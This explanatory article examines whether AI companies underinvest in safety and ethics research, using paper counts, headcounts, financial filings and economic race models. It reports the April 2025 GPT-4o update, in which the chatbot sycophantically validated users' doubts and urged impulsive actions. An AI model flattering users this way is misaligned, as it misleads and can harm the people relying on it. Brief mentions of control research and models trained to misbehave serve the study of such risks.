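# Investment in AI ethics and safety research compared with product deployment, and its effects on public opinion and institutions

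## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) work to make their systems more capable and to get them to customers. They also do some work to find out what the systems might get wrong and whom they might hurt. Many researchers, company employees and campaigners argue that the companies do too little of this checking, and that the public is worse off as a result, both in what people come to believe and in how well newsrooms, police forces and courts function. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, makes a moderate version of this claim, that work on responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with companies' use of AI in products and services.

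A case from April 2025 illustrates the critics' concern. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model that then wrote the replies of its chatbot, ChatGPT. (A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt.) Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model agreed with users far too readily. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this tendency to flatter or validate the user sycophancy. The update had reached all users by Friday, April 25, and OpenAI began restoring the old version the following Monday.

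OpenAI's automatic tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it early liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of the users' reaction. No test in the launch process measured flattery. OpenAI had people researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of that process. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models discouraged flattery at length.

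Experiments on what such flattery does to political attitudes followed some months later. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reported three of them, with 3,285 people. The release therefore came before the study of effects, as the critics say happens. It is much less clear what the case proves about spending. OpenAI had the researchers, but it had not connected their work to the decision to launch, and it overrode the testers who had doubts. A bigger research budget might not have changed either of those things.

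### Three claims in one

The complaint usually arrives as a single sentence, but it contains three claims:

1. Safety and ethics work is small beside product work (the imbalance).
2. It is smaller than it should be (the shortfall).
3. The shortfall changes what people believe or how institutions function (the consequence).

The imbalance can be measured once everyone agrees what to count, but a large imbalance does not show that safety spending is too low. A waterworks spends far less on testing its water than on pumping it, and the water may be safe. The natural standard is that safety spending is too low if moving one more dollar to it from product work would spare people more harm than the lost product work was worth. The harm has to include externalities, meaning harm to people other than those making the decision, which a company has weak reasons to count. By this standard, one dollar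 of safety work for every hundred dollars of product work could be plenty for a spelling checker, while equal spending could be too little for a system that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

Counts of harm need the same care. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, a public record of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, added 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. If AI use grew by more than 55% over the same period, incidents per use fell. Human editors also build the database largely from English-language media and highly visible cases, so the rise may partly be due to more coverage.

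The consequence is the hardest of the three to show, because it requires comparing the world with one that nobody has seen. If an experiment finds that a chatbot changes voters' views, it shows that AI affects opinion. Attributing that effect to too little research also requires believing that more research would have found it, that the company would then have changed the product, and that the changed product would have influenced people less. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. A company may know about an effect and release the product anyway, or may not know how to remove it. The chatbot may also change minds by giving people accurate reasons, in which case it isn't obvious that anyone should want to stop it.

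The GPT-4o update does fairly well on this test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had already applied a measure of flattery to a couple of dozen chat models. OpenAI has since promised to treat flattery as a reason to block a launch, and the version it restored gave more balanced replies. The case is weakest at the last step, because OpenAI's account includes no measurement of how those few days affected anyone's beliefs.

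### Safety, ethics, capabilities and deployment

Safety research aims to find, understand and prevent harmful or unintended behaviour of AI systems. Ethics research is work on fairness, rights, accountability and the social effects of AI systems. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Deployment means making a system available for real use by the public, by customers or within an organisation.

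According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), safety and ethics research developed as separate fields from the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use. Safety researchers started largely from concerns about technical reliability and the fear that a very capable system could escape control and even end human life. Ethics researchers started from harms already under way, such as biased decisions about credit or policing. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers by vocabulary. About 45% used only safety terms, 46% used only ethics terms, and fewer than 10% used both. More than four in five collaborations were within one field. The fields overlap more than these figures suggest, though. Among authors with at least two papers, half had a record that mixed the two fields, and Gyevnár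 and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found several research problems that both fields work on.

The split matters here because people in both fields warn of too little investment but mean different kinds of investment. Some critics on the ethics side argue that the attention to extinction draws money and talent away from helping people whom AI systems are hurting now. If a company doubled its safety budget, someone who accepts that argument could conclude that the shortfall had grown.

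The statistics also depend on how safety research is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts research as safety research if it aims to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. This includes much of what others call ethics, such as work on bias, but not arguments about what fairness ought to mean. It also excludes research on indirect effects, and ETO gives the example of a paper on how widespread AI might destabilise certain governments. Much of the research on AI and institutions would therefore not appear in ETO's count. ETO describes its numbers as estimates and the measurement as inherently imprecise.

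### How a language model becomes a product

Development starts with general training, called pre-training, in which the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, which gradually learns the patterns in it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The result is a base model, which the developer has not yet shaped into a helpful assistant.

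OpenAI shapes the model's behavior in post-training. It first trains the model on examples of ideal replies. Then it has the model write replies to many prompts, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores combine measures of whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, and liked by users. The flattery problem in April 2025 probably arose from this scoring. The update added a score that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

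The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot and that users usually do not see. Changing it requires no new training. OpenAI's staff rewrote theirs late on the Sunday night to reduce the chatbot's flattery, but fully restoring the old version took about another day.

Finally, the company places the model in an app. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a product that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. Other companies can rent the same model and build it into a customer-service bot. The setting can greatly change the effect on a reader, and a test of the model alone will miss that change. For example, a cautious three-paragraph answer in a chat window reads very differently when an app cuts it to one line on a locked phone.

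### Work that is both safety and product

All this makes some work very hard to classify. For example, training a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a weapon is safety work, because it prevents harmful behaviour. It is also product work, because few businesses will buy a chatbot that gives such help, and users leave if it refuses too much. When engineers decide which requests the chatbot should refuse, they are both protecting the public and tuning the product. They often do both in the same training run, where safety is one score among several, so there is no good way to say how many of the run's chips were used for safety.

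Reducing factual errors is even harder to classify as safety or product work, because an assistant that makes things up can mislead millions of people and is also a worse product. Ren and colleagues measured this overlap. They gave each chat model a general capability score based on twelve ordinary tests in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, then checked how closely the models' rankings on various safety tests matched their ranking on capability. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the correlation was 81%, where 100% would mean identical rankings. Maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two rival American college entrance exams, are about as closely correlated. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise the resulting rise in its truthfulness score as progress on safety, which the paper's title calls "safetywashing".

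By contrast, more capable chat models did worse on measures of flattery, with a correlation of minus 67%. These models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well behave differently. But the comparison suggests a useful test for any piece of work. If the next more capable model would have brought the same improvement anyway, the work is a poor candidate to count as safety research.

Not everyone who counts safety research asks that question. ETO leaves out research that improves accuracy in general, while Stanford HAI lists factuality among the dimensions of responsible AI, so one total can include a paper on reducing errors that another excludes. Any figure for safety spending depends on such choices, and a company that wants to look careful has an incentive to use a broad definition.

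### Two meanings of "effect on public opinion"

AI products can shape people's views on subjects such as gun control, a candidate or a war. People also form opinions about AI itself, such as whether to trust it, whether governments should regulate it and whether to believe AI companies. Writers often switch between these two kinds of opinion, but the evidence for them is quite different. Experiments are the best way to find out whether a chatbot shifts views on gun control, while researchers usually use surveys to learn what people think of chatbots.

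People's opinion of AI can change separately from their other opinions. A widely reported failure may turn them against AI without changing their other views, and influence that nobody notices may change their politics but not their trust in AI. AI failures can also affect trust in institutions. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that in December 2024 an AI feature on Apple's phones sent out a false news alert that seemed to come from the BBC. A reader who found out that the alert was false could have thought less of Apple, the BBC, or both.

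### How to read the experiments

In random assignment, researchers let chance decide who gets which chatbot. The groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference between them, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the chatbot. Simply comparing users of flattering chatbots with everyone else would reveal little about the chatbots' effect, because people with strong views may seek out chatbots that agree with them. Rathje and colleagues randomly assigned participants after asking about their attitudes and how certain they were of them, according to Tech Policy Press.

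Preregistration means that researchers file a public record of what they expect and how they will analyse the results before they collect the data. This helps stop them from fooling themselves by measuring twenty things and reporting only the one that changed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, preregistered three experiments with 2,405 people, in which a single conversation with a flattering AI left participants less willing to take responsibility. They also found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure is relative, so if humans approved of 40 actions in a hundred, the models would approve of about 60.

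Studies of attitudes use many different scales, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers spread around the average. If people answer on a scale from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 25 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves a person from the middle of the group to above 54% of it, and an effect of 0.5 moves the same person above 69%.

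Every such number comes with uncertainty, which researchers express as a confidence interval. The method for calculating a 95% interval would capture the true effect in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. For two groups of $n$ people each, the interval extends about $1.96\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations to either side of the estimate. With 500 people per group that is 0.12, so an estimated effect of 0.1 would have an interval from −0.02 to 0.22. The study could not rule out that the chatbot had no effect, or that its effect was twice the estimate, so "no significant effect" in a small study is weak evidence of no effect. Asking people about their attitudes beforehand can narrow the interval, by 40% if their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8.

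What an experiment can show also depends on its comparison group. An experiment that compares people who use a chatbot with people who don't measures the chatbot's effect on opinion. To measure the effect of a lack of safety work, researchers would have to compare the chatbot with a version that had received that work.

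## How much money, staff and research goes to safety and ethics

Nobody has a complete account of what the world spends on AI safety and ethics. Estimates therefore rely on counts of conference papers, posts on company websites or employees, or on attempts to divide a company's costs between safety and other work. All of these methods miss some safety and ethics work, and some probably overstate how much goes to safety.

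### Papers at the main conferences

The most useful recent count covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

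That 8.3% covers safety in a fairly narrow sense. A paper on whether a lending model treats black and white applicants alike belongs in the ethics class, and a paper on reducing factual errors belongs under truthfulness. The share for safety and ethics together must therefore include at least the ethics class as well as the 8.3%. The remaining class, "general capabilities", is less uniform than its name suggests. The model had only four classes to choose from, so it probably put papers on optimisation theorems and weather forecasting programs there too. The figures therefore don't mean that there is one safety paper for every eleven papers on making chatbots stronger.

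The safety papers are mostly technical. Of these, 657 are about interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside a model. Another 457 deal with alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour towards what its developers intend, and 298 with making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. A further 26 are about policy and governance. None of the 17 subject headings is about what AI does to public opinion, newsrooms or courts. Very little of the new work is about these effects, so the rise in safety papers offers little reassurance to people who worry mainly about them.

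Sorting papers by abstract may overcount safety research. Researchers write abstracts partly to attract reviewers, and if the word "safety" now appeals to reviewers, the model may be counting some papers for their wording rather than their content. The people who ran the count acknowledge that the line between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy, and they have published the model's reasoning for each paper so that others can check it. The 2026 figure also leaves out NeurIPS, which takes place late in the year, but this probably matters little because the three conferences have had similar shares.

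A bigger gap is that the count leaves out work that never goes to a conference, and safety researchers publish a great deal as preprints, reports and blog posts. The count contains only nine papers on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its users, and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. The count is better evidence of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research than of how much safety research exists.

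### The older figure of 2%

Georgetown's count, which uses the broad definition of safety research described earlier, was lower, at 2% of all AI research, according to the news site Semafor. American authors published 172,621 AI papers between 2017 and 2021, and 5% of them were on safety, compared with 1% of Chinese papers. The number of safety papers published each year more than quadrupled from 2017 to 2022.

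The 2% and 8.3% figures have different denominators, so they don't show that safety's share has quadrupled. Georgetown drew on a database of 260 million scholarly articles from every field. Its total can include papers about a hospital testing a program that reads scans, or an engineer using a neural network to schedule trains. Few such papers are about safety, so they lower the share.

Georgetown defined safety research more broadly, counting work on bias, for instance, which the conference count puts under ethics. This is probably why Georgetown's 2% is several times the conference count's 0.3% for 2019, even though Georgetown divided by a much larger body of research. Georgetown's figures also end around the time ChatGPT appeared, before the conference count's steepest rise, which came between 2023 and 2024.

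Georgetown's newer numbers show how much the count depends on the definition of safety research. Its Emerging Technology Observatory counts 11,829 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author, and puts that at 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide, roughly the number of papers on all subjects in the conference count. People can therefore make safety research look scarce by citing 2,328 papers or plentiful by citing 56,000, without inventing either figure.

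### What the companies publish

Academic databases are a poor measure of safety research at the companies that build the best-known chatbots. In the same Georgetown figures, Microsoft has 326 safety articles, IBM has 241, and Robert Bosch, the German maker of car parts and household appliances, has 93. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten. Bosch probably doesn't do more AI safety research than either of them, since both publish much of their work on their own websites, which a database of scholarly articles may not include.

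*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses those websites instead. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. A language model rated how likely each item was to be about safety based on its title, and a statistical model estimated how each company's safety share changed over time. OpenAI's share rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Anthropic's fell clearly, which surprised the analyst because Anthropic has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three. The analyst concludes that this reputation mostly dates from 2023.

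That conclusion goes too far, because the count left out Anthropic's separate website for alignment research. That site includes work on detecting lies by language models and a pilot exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models. If Anthropic moved its more technical safety posts there and published more product research on its main blog, its measured safety share would fall even if the company was doing more safety work. Google DeepMind's safety share is lower because it publishes a lot of natural science, which is unrelated to how it treats its language models.

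Even a complete list of publications would be a weak proxy for effort, because a post counts once whether it took a large team two years or one person two weeks. More seriously, companies choose what to publish. A company has good reason to keep a new way to train stronger models secret, because competitors could profit from it, while publishing a safety paper usually does the company little harm and may improve its reputation. If a company ran 100 research projects, ten of them on safety, and published eight of the safety projects and twelve of the others, safety would make up 40% of its publications but 10% of its projects.

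Companies also keep some safety work secret, such as details of a filter that would help people get around it. But they probably have a stronger incentive to hide capabilities research, so safety's share of their published papers is more likely to overstate its share of all their research than to understate it. A count of safety papers also doesn't show whether they address the risks of products that people already use.

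### Staff

Headcounts should be a closer measure of effort. The best-known recent one is in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. Olson writes that the people who focus on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and that investment in their jobs looks like "a rounding error" beside the money for making systems more powerful. Olson calls the staffing figures a rough estimate.

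The figures usually cited for Olson's column come from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary. It gives about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. According to the summary, the column does not disclose how Olson counted staff or which jobs qualified as safety. Without those details, the 3.4% is worth investigating but not reliable enough to use as a measurement.

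The percentage could change a great deal depending on the definition of "safety staff", which is missing. A company might include researchers studying deception in models, contractors who try to provoke bad answers, moderators who ban abusive customers, and lawyers who follow regulation. The denominator matters just as much, since the 11,000 employees presumably include salespeople, recruiters and accountants, who work on neither safety nor capabilities. If only 4,000 of them did research and engineering (an invented number), the same 373 people would be 9% of the technical staff. The average over four companies also hides large differences in team size. Mentat puts xAI's safety team at two or three people and OpenAI's at roughly 200.

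Counts of the wider field are also uncertain. When a reader questioned the numbers in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the author replied that the figures for non-technical organisations relied on guesses about what fraction of each one's staff worked on AI safety, and that some guesses may have been too high. The reader also asked why the count included Google DeepMind but not the governance teams at OpenAI or Anthropic.

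A company's research agenda and the names on its papers give an estimate of the size of its safety teams. The estimate includes people who work only on safety but misses engineers who spend a day a week on it, or who do safety and product work in the same training run. A headcount can also overstate a company's safety effort, because it fully counts staff whose findings do not reach the people deciding on a launch, as happened with OpenAI's researchers on emotional reliance in April 2025.

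### What the accounts show

Spending is the most direct measure, and the figures are better than they were a year ago. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has broken down the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, with each amount's share of the total.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
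|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Computing for serving customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), together with all other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | counted with staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The Chinese figures come from documents that the two companies had to publish when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less reliable, because Epoch AI took them from press reports of the company's own projections in December 2025. Those projections put revenue at $4.5 billion and the loss at $5.2 billion, and Epoch AI added the two to get total spending of $9.7 billion. The reports put spending on training models at $4.1 billion. They also gave a gross margin of 40%, meaning that 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, went on serving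 customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covers rent, marketing and other costs as well as wages, although people sometimes describe it as Anthropic's wage bill.

Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic, which it calls "somewhat speculative", have held up fairly well. Anthropic had to disclose its actual results when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, reports revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025 and spending of $4.381 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of that year. Epoch AI's two computing figures add up to $6.8 billion for the whole year, which would require about $2.4 billion in the last quarter. That is plausible, since the quarter before had cost about $2 billion.

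The table has no row for safety. Its categories show what the money bought and, for computing, whether it went to research or to customers. Safety work can fall under every row, so nobody can calculate a safety budget from these figures by subtraction. For example, an experiment on deception uses research computing, a filter that checks customers' messages uses the computers that serve those customers, and the people who design both draw salaries.

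Anthropic's share-offering document, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), might have filled the gap. On its cover, the company describes its legal form, the public benefit corporation, as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. That form requires Anthropic to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Prospective shareholders might reasonably want to know how much the safety commitment costs.

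Published accounts of Anthropic's filing do not include a figure for safety spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. Neither article gives a safety figure, and neither do Sacra's profile or the ten main takeaways listed by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the document closely. The filing may still contain one, but if it does, the people who studied it for investors did not think it worth reporting.

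Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". If that is right, a company's temptation to exaggerate its safety work depends on the audience. A company that wants to look careful to regulators may still want investors to think that safety will cost very little. Figures that companies disclose voluntarily could therefore be too high or too low, depending on who asked for them.

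A safety budget would not include the revenue a company gives up by cutting off customers or delaying a release for safety reasons. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Not every breach is dangerous, and Anthropic might never catch all of these customers. But cutting them all off would mean giving up far more than many estimates of what the whole world spends on safety research.

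### Government and charitable money

Public and charitable budgets are easier to see because the funders usually announce them. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, said in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. Both figures are older, initial commitments, so they indicate the scale of funding but not current spending.

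Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 million a day. The British government's initial sum, worth roughly $125 million at the time, would have covered a little more than one day of that spending. A public body that wanted to repeat a company's experiments at full size would run out of money almost at once, although a testing institute does not need to match a developer's computing budget.

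Charitable money for safety also comes largely from Open Philanthropy, which is credited in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference papers. The next two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, are credited in 10 and 8. Open Philanthropy has also paid for some of the counting of safety research. Semafor reported that it had given more than $100 million to the Georgetown centre that houses the Emerging Technology Observatory, and that Open Philanthropy's main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is a prominent advocate of AI safety. This funding doesn't make the 2% figure wrong, and the centre publishes its definition. But a total for "philanthropic spending on AI safety" could differ by $100 million depending on whether it includes the centre, a think tank that works on many aspects of technology and security.

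### How to get almost any ratio

People who argue about the imbalance often reduce it to a single ratio, anywhere from about 100 to 1 to 10,000 to 1. A hypothetical example shows how reasonable people could reach such different ratios.

The share of a company's spending that goes to safety depends on what counts as safety. Suppose Anthropic spent $100 million in 2025 on safety research in a narrow sense, which might pay for 100 researchers at $500,000 each and $50 million of experiments. Suppose also that the total rises to $1 billion when it includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering customers' messages, investigating abuse, and security and policy work. Both safety figures are invented. Against total spending of $9.7 billion, safety's share would be about 1% under the narrow definition and 10% under the broad one.

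The choice of what to compare safety with moves the ratio even further:

| Invented safety spending | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | All of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, $9.7 billion | 10 to 1 |
| $100 million | Its research computing in 2025, $4.1 billion | 41 to 1 |
| $100 million | All of its expenses in 2025, $9.7 billion | 97 to 1 |
| $100 million | Its expenses in the third quarter of 2026, times four, $70 billion | 700 to 1 |
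| $100 million | Its commitments to buy and lease computing and other services, $895.4 billion | about 9,000 to 1 |

The last two rows are bad comparisons. The fourth compares safety spending from 2025 with the costs of a much larger company in 2026, and the fifth compares one year of safety work with contracts that run as far as 2045. Readers could not see these mismatches in a headline of "9,000 to 1", and each number behind it would be defensible by itself.

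Differences in what gets counted may also lie behind the ratios people quote. One version sets $0.1 billion of safety spending worldwide against $200 billion for capabilities, or 2,000 to 1. It comes without a derivation, so readers can't tell whether the $0.1 billion includes work inside the companies or whether the $200 billion includes data centres that mainly serve customers. Until someone publishes the calculation, neither this ratio nor the more extreme ones deserve much weight. A rule requiring companies to spend a minimum share on safety would face the same problem, since a company could meet a 10% requirement by classifying more of its existing work as safety.

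Anthropic spent less on safety than on everything else combined in 2025. Matching the two would have required about $4.85 billion for safety, more than the company spent on all its research computing, and no plausible definition of safety spending reaches that figure. The disagreement is over whether the ratio of other spending to safety spending is closer to ten to one or to several hundred to one.

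### Is safety catching up?

Safety's share of papers at the three conferences grew more than 25-fold in seven years. This growth is the best evidence against the critics, because it suggests that not everyone neglects the field.

The multiple is large partly because the classifier found only nine safety papers from 2019, so classifying a few papers differently would change it a lot. If the classifier missed eighteen papers from that year, the rise would be about ninefold. But it found 999 papers from 2026, and no plausible error in the 2019 count would erase that growth. The growth also comes mainly from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one. The search for links misses some, but it can't have missed enough to reverse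 the trend. Ordinary AI researchers have taken up the subject, or at least have begun to describe their work in its terms.

The 2% figure for safety's share of AI research is therefore out of date, at least for the leading conferences. But the absolute gap between safety and other research has widened. The shares imply that the annual number of papers on other subjects rose by about 8,000, from roughly 3,000 in 2019 to 11,000 in 2026, while the number on safety rose by about 1,000. Whether the growth in safety research matters more than the widening gap depends on what safety research is for. If it is meant to solve a fixed set of problems, a hundred times as many papers is a very large improvement, however much other research grows. If every new capability brings new ways to fail, safety work has to grow along with the rest.

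The trend in papers is also weak evidence about the companies. Semafor noted that large technology firms have published less of their research since ChatGPT made it commercially valuable. When a company withholds a capabilities paper, safety's share of published papers rises, even if no one does more safety work.

Product spending has also grown much faster than safety research. The number of safety papers roughly doubled each year between 2019 and 2026, while Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure rose from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026. Papers and dollars are different units, and Anthropic is one unusually fast-growing company. But its safety budget would also have had to grow more than fourfold to keep its share of the company's spending, and it is unclear from the reported costs whether it did.

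## Why competing companies may spend too little on safety

Economists judge whether companies spend too little on safety by comparing what a company would spend if it cared only about its own profit with what would suit everyone else. Bengio and colleagues give the usual reason to expect a gap between the two, that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a woman without her consent, most of the harm falls on her and little on the company that built the system.

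### Harm that falls on other people

A small model gives a feel for the size of the gap. Suppose that a product will cause one serious harm with probability $p_0$ if the company does no safety work. Spending $s$ on safety lowers that probability to $p_0e^{-ks}$, where $k$ measures how well the spending works. If the harm occurs, it costs $L$. The company then wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss:

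$$s + p_0e^{-ks}L$$

This total is lowest when the last dollar of safety spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens at

$$s^{*} = \frac{\ln(k\,p_0\,L)}{k}$$

The company puts its own loss into this formula. The best amount for society comes from the same formula with everyone's losses, including the company's. Subtracting one from the other gives the shortfall:

$$\frac{\ln(L_{\text{social}}/L_{\text{firm}})}{k}$$

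In an example with invented numbers, money is measured in units of $100 million and k is 0.5, so each $100 million spent on safety removes about 39% of the remaining risk. The initial risk is 10%, and the harm would cost the company $10 billion and society $100 billion. The company spends about $320 million, while the best amount for society is about $780 million.

The gap in risk is much larger than the gap in spending. The company's $320 million removes about four-fifths of the avoidable risk and lowers the chance of harm to 2%, but the best level for society is 0.2%. Spending another $460 million would reach that level and cut society's expected loss from $2 billion to $200 million. The company leaves the harm ten times as likely as it should be because it bears a tenth of the loss, and this factor of ten stays the same whatever k and the initial risk are.

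The formulas hold only if the first dollar of safety spending saves more than a dollar ($k\,p_0\,L > 1$). Otherwise the company does best to spend nothing, which in the example happens when it stands to lose less than $2 billion, however much everyone else stands to lose.

A company doesn't bear all the harm its product causes, but it doesn't collect all the benefits either, so customers also lose something when safety work delays a launch. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a company without rivals would launch at the right time for society if the ratio of harm to others to the company's own liability equals the ratio of customers' gain to its profit. For example, if outsiders lose nine dollars for each dollar of liability and customers gain nine for each dollar of profit, the incentives to launch too early and too late cancel out. So the harm AI companies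 impose on others does not by itself prove that they launch too early. Proving that would also require measuring the benefits, which may go to different people from those harmed.

### Findings that anyone can use

Even a company that paid for all the harm its product caused would have a reason to spend too little on safety research. Suppose OpenAI found a reliable way to stop chatbots from flattering people, and published it. Google and Anthropic could then use the method for free. Economists call such a finding a public good, because one company can use it without leaving less for the others, and nobody can stop them from using it once it is public. OpenAI would have little reason to count the benefit to its rivals' users when deciding whether to pay for the research.

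In the same model, consider a case where five identical companies would each lose $10 billion if their own product caused the harm, and any company's research lowers the risk for all five. As a group, they would do best to spend about $640 million in total. But once the total reaches $320 million, a company that spends another dollar saves itself less than a dollar, so none of them spends more. The five together spend only as much as one would have spent alone, and each would prefer that the other four pay.

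This applies much more to some safety work than to other work. Adjusting one chatbot's refusals mostly helps that chatbot, whereas a good method for measuring whether chatbots shift people's politics would help every developer, regulator and newsroom. Companies do publish safety research, partly for reasons the model leaves out. For example, researchers like to publish, and a disaster at one company could lead to regulation of all of them, so each has a stake in its rivals' safety. Public and charitable funding can fill part of the remaining gap.

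### Racing for a prize

The best-known model of how a race can further reduce safety is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum $\mu$, then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

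A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case has $n$ teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in place of a rival is worth $se$. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and those wins are now more dangerous by $\varepsilon$. The gain and the cost balance at

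$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both mean fewer precautions. A high $\mu$ means more precautions, because a team then gains little ground by dropping them.

Knowing more about the race usually makes it more dangerous. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and $\mu$ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
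|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front. However, adding teams lowers the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had little need to take risks. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers knew almost nothing about their own capability. Companies now publish test scores with their models, so they know more about their own capability and that of their rivals.

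*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that competitors take more risks when they fall behind. It describes a two-player race in which people could take risks to advance faster. The players were not running companies and bore the risks themselves, so the experiment tests how rivalry affects risk-taking, but not whether people act differently when their risks endanger others.

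*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more companies are in the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Past a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they can expect to lose more than they gain from reaching AGI. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

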